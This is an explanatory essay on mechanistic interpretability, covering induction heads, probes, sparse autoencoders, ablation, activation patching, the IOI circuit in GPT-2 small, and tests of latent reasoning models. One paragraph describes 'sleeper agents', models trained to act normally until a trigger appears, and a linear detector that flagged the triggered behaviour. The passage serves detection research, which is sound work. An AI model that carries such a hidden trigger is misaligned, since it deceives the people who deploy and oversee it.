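# Explaining why a neural network learned a circuit: evidence from activations, interventions and training

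## What is a learned circuit, and what does it mean to explain one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Still, some of these mechanisms have been small enough to analyse piece by piece. A circuit is a set of connected components inside a trained network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The field that looks for circuits is called mechanistic interpretability.

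Explaining a circuit can mean saying what the trained network does with it, or saying why training produced it. Researchers have many methods for the first task and fewer for the second, and they disagree about how far the methods for the first can also be used for the second. Readers need some vocabulary about transformers to follow that disagreement. The transformer is the architecture behind current language models, and most work on circuits studies it.

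### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer or component produces for a given input is called an activation. The model then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. The model's weights are also lists of numbers, but they stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input.

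Each layer adds its result to the vector that it received, so that

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP, both described below. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that the components so far have added. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every component "reads" from the stream by a linear projection and "writes" to it by addition. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for components to write into separate subspaces without disturbing one another. What one component writes stays there unless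 a later one cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate or subtract one component's contribution.

There is one residual stream per token position, and attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. At each position a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The weight that position i places on position j, which in a language model may be i itself or any earlier position, is

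aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. When aᵢⱼ is large, researchers say that the head attends from i to j. Queries and keys thus settle where the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices settle what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues show that these two jobs separate cleanly, and an induction head depends on the separation.

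The other part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream at that position, the W's and b's are weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the MLP's neurons, typically four for each dimension of the stream. Many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated, so researchers have moved to a more general unit, the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is predictive of a concept and causally relevant to its expression. The structure may be a single direction, or it may be a curve or surface, usually called a representation manifold, such as a circle on which the days of the week lie in order.

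Barez and colleagues define a circuit more exactly as a subgraph of the model's full computational graph, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges.

The weights start out, as a rule, as random numbers. Training needs a measure of error, the loss; for a language model this is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At step t the procedure takes a batch of text, calculates how the loss L would change with each weight, and moves all the weights θ a little way in the direction that reduces it:

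θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Developers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

### A worked example: the induction head

The most closely studied circuit in language models continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B, and A then appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which the circuit favours "sat". The circuit requires two attention heads in different layers.

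The first is a previous-token head, which attends from every token to the one before it, based on position alone. At the position of "sat", it reads the embedding of "cat", transforms it with its value and output matrices, and adds the result to the stream. In notation adapted from *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the embedding is E(cat) and the transformed copy is P(cat). The stream at "sat" now holds E(sat) + P(cat), which encodes both the current token and the previous one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the subspace that holds P(cat) to a variable in a program, whose value a later step looks up.

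The induction head itself performs the later step. At the second "cat", the last token so far, this head forms its query from E(cat). It forms its keys from the P part of the stream, so the key at each position reflects the token one place to the left. The query for "cat" therefore matches the key at "sat", and the head attends there. If the head compared plain embeddings instead, it would attend to the first "cat", one place too early, and could copy only "cat". To copy "sat", the head computes a value from E(sat) at that position, and the output matrix turns this value into a vector that raises the logit of "sat". Elhage and colleagues report that if the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

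A single attention layer cannot do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information at the start, so an earlier layer has to add some. The paper also stresses that an induction head is a mechanism that regular attention heads learn during standard training, not a special type of component. A transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs was enough to demonstrate this.

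Nothing in the steps above depends on which tokens A and B are, so the mechanism should work even on meaningless text. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the token after the earlier occurrence. Olsson and colleagues then defined an induction head as any head that shows two properties on a repeated random sequence: prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed the current one last time, and copying, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to.

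The definition makes such heads easy to find in models that weren't built for studying them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. On random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 (layer number first, then head number) scored highest for attending to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 had two of the five highest induction scores and were among the twenty heads that contributed most to the next-token prediction on repeated sequences. Both previous-token heads are in earlier layers than both induction heads, as the mechanism requires.

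Real models are more complicated than the two-head sketch. Elhage and colleagues first found that the induction heads in their two-layer model drew on a single previous-token head. After fixing a software bug, they found that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. In larger models, Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads that match tokens merely similar to A and complete them with something similar to B. They propose that such heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more of a text. Their evidence for this is causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

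### Use and origin

The last few paragraphs concern the question of use, which covers which heads in a finished model take part, what each one writes, and how that affects the output. The question of origin is why training produced the circuit. A researcher could answer every question of use for GPT-2 small, down to the last matrix entry, and still not know why training had produced an induction head there, when the weights started as random numbers and the loss had no term for repeated patterns.

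In *Position*, a paper on the study of training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two questions, "what computations does this model perform?" and "why did these computations develop?", and find that most work in mechanistic interpretability answers only the first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly says that the field has generally prioritized describing learned mechanisms, and that how and why they form remains a rich opportunity for research. Induction heads are a partial exception, since researchers have tracked their formation across training checkpoints.

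Questions about a circuit's origin can also be more or less specific. We can ask why GPT-2 small has any induction heads, or why they ended up at 5.5 and 6.9 in particular. The answer to the second question may be little more than chance in the random initialization. Biderman and colleagues observe that a researcher who studies a phenomenon across models with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run) has already decided, perhaps without noticing, that details peculiar to one seed are noise and need no explanation.

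### The chain from data to output

A little notation helps to keep the two questions apart. Let D be the training data, L the loss together with the rule for reducing it, N the architecture, θ₀ the initial weights and s the order in which the data arrive. Training turns these into the final weights θ:

(D, L, N, θ₀, s) → θ

When someone runs the finished model on an input x, the weights and the input determine the activations h, and these determine the output y:

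(N, θ, x) → h → y

The question of origin concerns the first line, and the question of use concerns the second. The architecture appears in both because it affects which weights training can produce and determines how the trained weights act on an input. The data and the initial weights affect y only through θ, and different training histories could in principle produce the same θ.

Each kind of evidence enters this chain at a particular place.

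| Kind of evidence | What the researcher does | Place in the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Records activations on many inputs and analyses them | Reads h, changes nothing |
| Ablation | Sets a component's activation to zero, to an average or to its value on another input | Sets part of h |
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another | Sets part of h |
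| Geometry intervention | Moves an activation to a chosen place on or off a representation manifold | Sets part of h |
| Comparison of checkpoints | Applies any of the methods above to weights saved during training | Reads the path from θ₀ to θ |
| Training intervention | Changes the data, loss, architecture or activations while training runs | Acts upstream of θ |

In an ablation experiment, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The models' predictions on synthetic token sequences fell to chance, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference.

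The word "mechanistic" does not show which of these methods a study used. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four senses of the word. The narrow technical sense requires a causal claim about how intermediate representations bring about some part of the change from input to output. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's activations or weights, including pure observation. The other two senses are cultural and refer to work done either by the particular community that adopted the label after 2020 or by the whole field of AI interpretability. The paper also mentions a stricter proposal, under which an explanation is mechanistic only if it traces a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. The usual account of the induction head would fail that standard because it leaves out how the model detects that its input is a repeating pattern,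 and how it gets from attending to the earlier occurrence to the final prediction. Even the strict proposal concerns only causes in the second line of the chain, between x and y, so a study can be mechanistic in every technical sense and make no claim about training.

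## What does a pattern in the activations show?

Researchers usually start studying a trained model by observing its activations, because these are easy to record. It is harder to find a pattern among thousands of vectors and decide what it is evidence of.

### Ways of finding a pattern

When the researcher already has a property in mind, the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Suppose the property is part of speech. The researcher runs the model over labelled text, saves the activation hᵢ for each word i together with its label yᵢ, and fits

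p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

by choosing the W and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

This is the same kind of loss that trains a language model, but gradient descent adjusts only W and b and leaves the model's own weights fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on words not used to fit the probe. This probe is linear because it only multiplies h by a matrix and adds a constant. An MLP probe adds one or more nonlinear layers between h and the output, so it can also extract information that h encodes nonlinearly.

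Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variance, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two directions may reveal clusters, lines or loops, such as a circle of weekdays. Barez and colleagues mention that Elman used PCA in 1991, before transformers existed, to follow the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

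A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for many directions at once. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a long list:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and z has more entries than h, often many times more. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping most entries of z at zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), for example, applied an SAE to a transformer trained on neural recordings and kept only the k largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, which the researcher names by looking at the inputs that make the corresponding entry of z large. The list of features depends partly on the SAE. Biderman and colleagues point to evidence that SAEs with different random initialisations can learn different features from the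 same model.

The last approach reads intermediate activations through the model's own vocabulary. A transformer turns its final residual-stream vector into logits by multiplying it by an unembedding matrix, W_U. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an earlier layer ℓ:

logitsₗ = W_U hₗ

In an example from Barez and colleagues, the logit lens is applied to the sequence A B C A B. It might show C entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6 of a twelve-layer model and reaching first place at the final layer, which would reveal the effect of an induction head partway through the model. The method assumes that middle layers already use the format that the output layer expects, which they may not. The tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer that brings the layer's prediction close to the model's final prediction. But a correction fitted to the final prediction can skip over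 the intermediate steps that the researcher hoped to see.

### What a successful readout establishes

A probe with high accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations. For fixed weights, an activation is a function of the input, so it can't contain information about the property that the input lacked. A powerful enough classifier could have decoded the property from the raw text. If the probe is linear, its accuracy also shows that a single matrix can extract the information at this layer. A failed probe is harder to interpret, since either the information is missing or the probe was too weak to find it.

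A probe may find information that later layers never use. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a simple example. Suppose the activation space consists of two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains a complete record of some fact, but the rest of the network takes input only from Z₂. A probe on the whole space would succeed, even though the record in Z₁ would have no effect on the output. They add that linear maps are quite powerful when activations have many dimensions, so it wouldn't be surprising if one picked out some simple aspect of the world that the network ignores.

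Probes can also succeed by detecting a property that correlates with the intended one. Word frequency correlates with part of speech, for example, so a probe that seems to detect nouns might be detecting frequency.

### Controls for probes

A probe learns too, and some of its accuracy may come from its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, reject an older comparison of probes to thermometers. They compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as on their materials. To measure the skill separately they introduced control tasks. For part of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the whole text with these tags, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. Nothing about grammar helps with this task. The probe has to memorise which word goes with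 which tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains why this matters for the real task: a probe could also have learned that "walk" is a verb by memorising the word, without using any grammatical information in the model. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. This is one reason researchers prefer simple probes.

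A high score on a control task doesn't have to come from the probe's capacity alone. The task's random tags depend only on which word is being tagged, and a language model's activations normally encode the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt, and it scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption behind the control task that random labels can't be present in the representation.

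A control is more useful when it targets the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved only the position effect. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

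### Untrained networks as a baseline

A researcher can also run the same analysis on a network whose weights are still random. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this a standard test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most for a classifier's decision. They compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one of the same architecture and from one trained on shuffled labels. If a map hardly changes, we can't learn much from it about what the network learned. Some popular methods produced maps that looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed.

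The outcome of a comparison with a random network also depends on the test images, so a failure may reflect the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, and trained one model to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test.

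Features found by sparse autoencoders raise the same problem. Researchers often score these features automatically by having a language model describe each one and measuring how well the description predicts which inputs activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that such scores fail to separate a trained transformer from a random one. One likely reason is that a random transformer still gives different words different vectors, so its activations retain much of the structure of the text. A high score is therefore no evidence that training produced the feature, although the trained and random models may still have different features.

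*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general problem of false positives. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues say that probes, SAEs, feature attribution and even causal analyses can likewise give plausible explanations of random networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes.

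### Why the largest pattern may not be the most important

Even a pattern that passes these controls can mislead about importance. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that features which a network uses equally can take up very different shares of the variance in its activations. A small invented example shows how this is possible. Let f₁ and f₂ be two independent features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activation be

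h = 5f₁u + f₂v

where u and v are unit vectors at right angles. The variance is 25 along u and 1 along v, so f₁ accounts for 25/26 of the total, or about 96%. A later layer can still recover both features perfectly by dividing the first coordinate by five. PCA would put f₁ first and make f₂ look like a minor detail, even if the output depended on both to the same degree.

Trained networks tend to favour simple features, and training usually produces those first. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that the gap between a simple feature and a harder one narrowed when researchers trained a network on the harder one first. Order explains only part of the gap. As another difference, the paper notes that a nonlinear feature can have several representations that no linear map converts into each other. For instance, a network could compute "exactly one of A and B" from detectors for "A without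 B" and "B without A", or from detectors for "A or B" and "both". A feature's share also depends on how common it is in the data and where it occurs in a sequence.

The same bias affects representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by checking whether they place the same pairs of inputs close together or far apart. Features with high variance dominate the distances between inputs. Two networks could look alike because they share one simple feature, even if they differ in everything else they compute.

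### The case of latent reasoning models

The most direct comparison between visible patterns and their use comes from Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They studied latent reasoning models, which replace written intermediate steps with vectors. After reading a prompt x, such a model passes through K extra positions. At each one it takes its last hidden state hₜ and feeds it back in as the next input vector:

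hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

F is the transformer, and g is either a learned function or the identity function. The hidden states hₜ are the latent thoughts, and the feedback is the model's recurrence. After K steps (K = 6 in this study), the model writes its answer as ordinary text.

Nobody can read latent thoughts directly, so researchers have looked for patterns in them. Training for one model, Coconut, starts with written reasoning and replaces it with latent thoughts in stages. On problems about paths through a graph, its developers found that early thoughts spread probability over several possible next nodes, while later thoughts concentrated it on the nodes that led to the target. They interpreted this as something like a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. A second model, CODI, learns to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts. On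 arithmetic problems, researchers decoded intermediate results from these thoughts and concluded that CODI used the thoughts as a scratchpad.

Aswal and colleagues trained both models from GPT-2 small, along with controls. The most important control, pause-as-thought, had the same input format and staged training as Coconut, but used learned, fixed vectors at the thought positions instead of feeding hidden states back. If recurrence produced the search, this control shouldn't show it. Another control, Coconutᵤ, kept the recurrence but disrupted the training schedule by using an example from the wrong stage 30% of the time. They also examined the original GPT-2 and a version trained on written reasoning.

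To test the search claim, they stopped each model after k thoughts, added the word "Every", and measured the probability of each candidate node at the corresponding depth of the graph. Between zero and four thoughts, the share of problems in which Coconut's most probable candidate was correct rose from 63.8% to 92.9%. Entropy, scaled so that 1 means an even spread over the candidates, fell from 0.43 to 0.14. Both changes match the original finding. But in the control without recurrence, the share also rose, from 65.1% to 97.3%, and entropy fell from 0.51 to 0.13. In Coconutᵤ, which has recurrence, the share fell from 90.7% to 70.9%. So recurrence was neither necessary for the pattern nor enough to produce it, and the training schedule made a large difference.

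The scratchpad results were similar. The researchers applied the output vocabulary to the final-layer state at each thought position and counted how often the decoded tokens matched a correct intermediate result. CODI's match rate alternated between about 70–75% at even-numbered positions and under 1% at odd ones. The model trained on written reasoning, which had never learned to use latent thoughts, showed a weaker alternation between roughly 36–52% and 7–12%. Across all positions, the control without recurrence had the highest match rate at 62.1%, compared with 45.4% for Coconut and 41.5% for CODI, although it was the least accurate of the four latent-thought models on the arithmetic. The decoded results also didn't follow the order expected of a scratchpad. CODI's first thought matched the first step of the written solution in 63.9% of problems, but its third thought matched the third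 step in only 15.3%.

These comparisons leave open whether the models need their thoughts at all. Aswal and colleagues tested that by removing every thought position before the answer. The figures are percentages of problems answered correctly:

| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, thoughts removed | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
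| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconutᵤ | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Without its thoughts, Coconut solved one fewer of 500 problems on the graph task, where the search pattern had appeared, but its accuracy on arithmetic fell by 28 percentage points. The same training recipe therefore produced thoughts that mattered a lot for accuracy on one task and very little on the other, and the decoded patterns didn't predict which. Coconutᵤ even improved on arithmetic without its thoughts.

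A defender of the search interpretation could reply that Coconut does search while it has its thoughts, and falls back on another method when it doesn't. Removal can't rule this out, so the researchers also used activation patching, from the original run into a run on a prompt with a different answer, to see how far the original output came back. With KL for the divergence from the original output, they defined

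recovery = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(unpatched)

On the graph task, copying in all the prompt positions cut Coconut's divergence from 15.3 to 1.6, a recovery of about 0.90. Copying in the thoughts recovered almost nothing. On arithmetic, copying in the thoughts together gave the best recovery in Coconut, Coconutᵤ and CODI. The fallback reply is hard to defend for the graph task, because the thoughts had little influence there even when they were present.

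The latent thoughts had some influence, however. Aswal and colleagues used the gradients of the loss to find the directions in each thought to which the answer was most sensitive. In Coconut on the graph task, they needed about 12 such directions out of 768 dimensions. Deleting these directions changed nothing, but strongly amplifying them changed answers more often than amplifying random directions did. On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive directions reduced accuracy, while deleting random ones didn't. They conclude that the use of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. The graph result supports this less well than the arithmetic result does, because strong amplification can push activations to places they never reach in normal operation.

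A repeat with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct supported the main conclusions but changed some details. Coconut scored 99.6% on the graph task with or without its thoughts, while removing them lowered its arithmetic score from 33.2% to 12.1%. The control again reproduced the search pattern, but Coconutᵤ no longer reversed it, and CODI's alternation disappeared. The clearest mismatch was in Coconutᵤ, which had the highest arithmetic score of the four latent-thought models, 51.7%, but the lowest hit rate, 9.0%. On the graph task, its thoughts formed perfectly separate clusters in a PCA plot, one for each step, yet removing the thoughts left its accuracy at 99.8%.

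All of these models are small, and each learned only one task. But the original claims were also about particular models and tasks, and the patterns appeared in those same models and tasks without the proposed mechanism.

### Where observation helps, and where it stops

Sometimes it's enough to know that information is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. A linear detector, fitted to a few contrasting prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. It worked without any account of how the behaviour came about.

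Finding hypotheses by observation also takes the least compute. Once the activations are saved, a researcher can probe them for hundreds of concepts and then run interventions, which take more compute, on the few that look promising. The same analysis works on any saved checkpoint, so it can show when a pattern first became decodable. Aswal and colleagues examined only the final models but released the intermediate checkpoints for this kind of analysis.

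Other evidence is needed to establish whether the model uses a pattern and where the pattern came from. It may not even come from the model's computation. Li and colleagues call a representation "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract it directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of some social and geographical facts, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't show that the network's computation produced it. Li and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the well-known linear representations of places and dates in language models are learned in this sense.

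Their second example uses a theorem of Takens. Suppose a network receives one number at a time from a system with n hidden variables. Under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive observations already contains a faithful picture of the whole system, so finding such a picture in the activations needn't mean the network learned much. The desired output can also force a pattern. If a network's task is to classify the sentiment of a text, it's no surprise to find sentiment in its middle layers. As one check on whether the input explains a pattern, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the layers before the probe with a random function and testing whether a probe can still recover the pattern.

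A pattern that passes these tests probably came from training, but the tests don't identify what in the training was responsible. Aswal and colleagues got a hint from the disturbed schedule of Coconutᵤ only because they could compare it with a second model that had a different history. The variance biases make it hard to work backwards from one model. A feature may dominate the activations because it is simple, because the network learned it early, or because it is common in the data, and a PCA plot of the finished network would look the same in each case.

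## What does removing or replacing part of the network show?

A probe may decode information that the rest of the network ignores. To test whether the network uses an activation, a researcher can change it, run the later layers on the new value and see what happens to the output. This gives causal evidence, but its meaning depends on the new value and how the later layers respond to it.

### Ablation

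The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input, usually chosen at random.

The choice of ablation method can reverse the result. Suppose a head writes the number 10 on every input, and a later neuron computes ReLU(h − 9), where h is what the head wrote. The neuron normally outputs 1. Zero ablation changes that output to 0, while mean and resample ablation replace the 10 with another 10 and change nothing. The network needs the constant, but the head carries no information about the input. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, reports that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components relied on average activations in this way.

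### Activation patching

Activation patching is a more controlled form of resampling. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to". In the clean run, the model processes the first prompt and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes the second. In the patched run, it processes the second prompt again, but with the activation of one component, c, copied from the clean run. Let m be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The indirect effect of c is

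IE(c) = m(patched) − m(corrupted)

and the share of the behaviour that it restores is

IE(c) / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

If m is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 1.4 in the patched run, the indirect effect is 4.9 and the share is 70%. The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis. Changing the prompt affects the output along many routes, and the indirect effect is the part of the change in output that passes through c.

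This experiment tests whether c's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour while everything else stays corrupted. Copying c's corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether its clean activation is necessary. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose heads A and B each write 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let s be the sum of their outputs. One network computes a logit difference of 4 × min(s, 1), where two ReLU neurons can produce min(s, 1) as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). Another computes 4 × ReLU(s − 1).

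| Heads with their clean activation | 4 × min(s, 1) | 4 × ReLU(s − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 4 | 0 |
| B only | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the min(s, 1) network, removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who removed heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though restoring either one to the corrupted run recovers the full value of 4. In the ReLU(s − 1) network, each head is necessary but not sufficient for the behaviour.

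### The indirect-object-identification circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the indirect-object-identification (IOI) task. The model should complete it with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the repeated subject. Across 100,000 such prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The success rate depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI.

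*Interpretability in the Wild* worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen paths. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, the paper ran an IOI prompt but took that head's contribution to the final output from a prompt with three unrelated names. All other heads kept their original activations. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 strongly supported the correct name. They attended mostly to "Mary", and their weights copied whatever name they attended to, so the paper calls them Name Movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

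Next they patched the paths into the Name Movers' queries, which control where these heads attend. Patching four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect, making the Name Movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". These four S-Inhibition heads draw on the second "John" and pass on signals about the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The position signal had the larger effect.

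The researchers then traced the circuit one step further back, to the heads that detect the repetition. Two of them attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, but here their output marks the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next token. Altering the position signal from all four heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing the names while keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

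The final circuit has 26 heads. To measure its faithfulness, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it. The average logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of it. They left the MLPs intact in this test, and the model failed the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. The circuit therefore describes what the attention heads do when the MLPs are working.

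The circuit also helped the researchers predict errors. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of the subject instead gave a rate of 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a few heads with a direct effect on the logits, but not all of these attended to the two names.

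### Interchange interventions and DAS

Path patching builds an explanation up from the components. A researcher can also start with a proposed algorithm and look for its variables in the network. For IOI, the algorithm might store the position of the repeated name, first or second, in a variable V and output the name in the other position. An interchange intervention takes two prompts, a base b and a source s, and gives V the value it has on s while the algorithm runs on b. It then makes the corresponding swap of activations in the network. If the activation really plays the role of V, the two outputs should match. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of pairs for which they do:

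IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[network(b, h ← h(s)) = algorithm(b, V ← V(s))]

Here 1[…] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A variable may occupy only part of an activation, spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, therefore learns which part to swap. Let Q be a matrix whose k columns are orthonormal directions, meaning that they have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The patched activation is

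h′ = h(b) + QQᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

This replaces the k coordinates along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts Q, with the network's weights fixed, to make the network's output after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

The 2022 IOI circuit showed which heads pass on the position signal. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used DAS to find one direction that carries this signal in the residual stream after layer 8, between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. On prompts with new names and templates, patching this direction flipped the model's choice of name 74.8% of the time. The S-Inhibition heads write to the direction, and it lies close to the one that most affects the Name Movers' attention. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.78, whereas random directions in that space would score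 about 0.03.

### Self-repair and redundancy

When the IOI researchers knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over. Later heads read from the residual stream, so removing one head's output also changes their input, and they may respond by writing more of the missing signal. An ablation therefore measures the net effect of the loss and the compensation, which almost cancelled here. Before the knockout, four of the eight strongest backups resembled ordinary Name Movers, two copied both names about equally, and two favoured the subject.

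Path patching partly avoids the problem because it keeps other heads at their original activations while measuring a direct effect. It could therefore identify the Name Movers even though the model performed almost as well without them. The researchers found the backups only when they repeated the analysis after knocking out the Name Movers.

Redundancy causes trouble without any compensation, as in the min(s, 1) network, where either head was enough all along. Faithfulness doesn't detect this. A circuit that contains only head A reproduces the full output, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. The IOI researchers therefore added a test of completeness. If C is the circuit, M the full model, F the mean logit difference and K any set of heads from the circuit, then

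|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. In the invented network, removing A leaves the one-head circuit with nothing, while the full network still scores 4.

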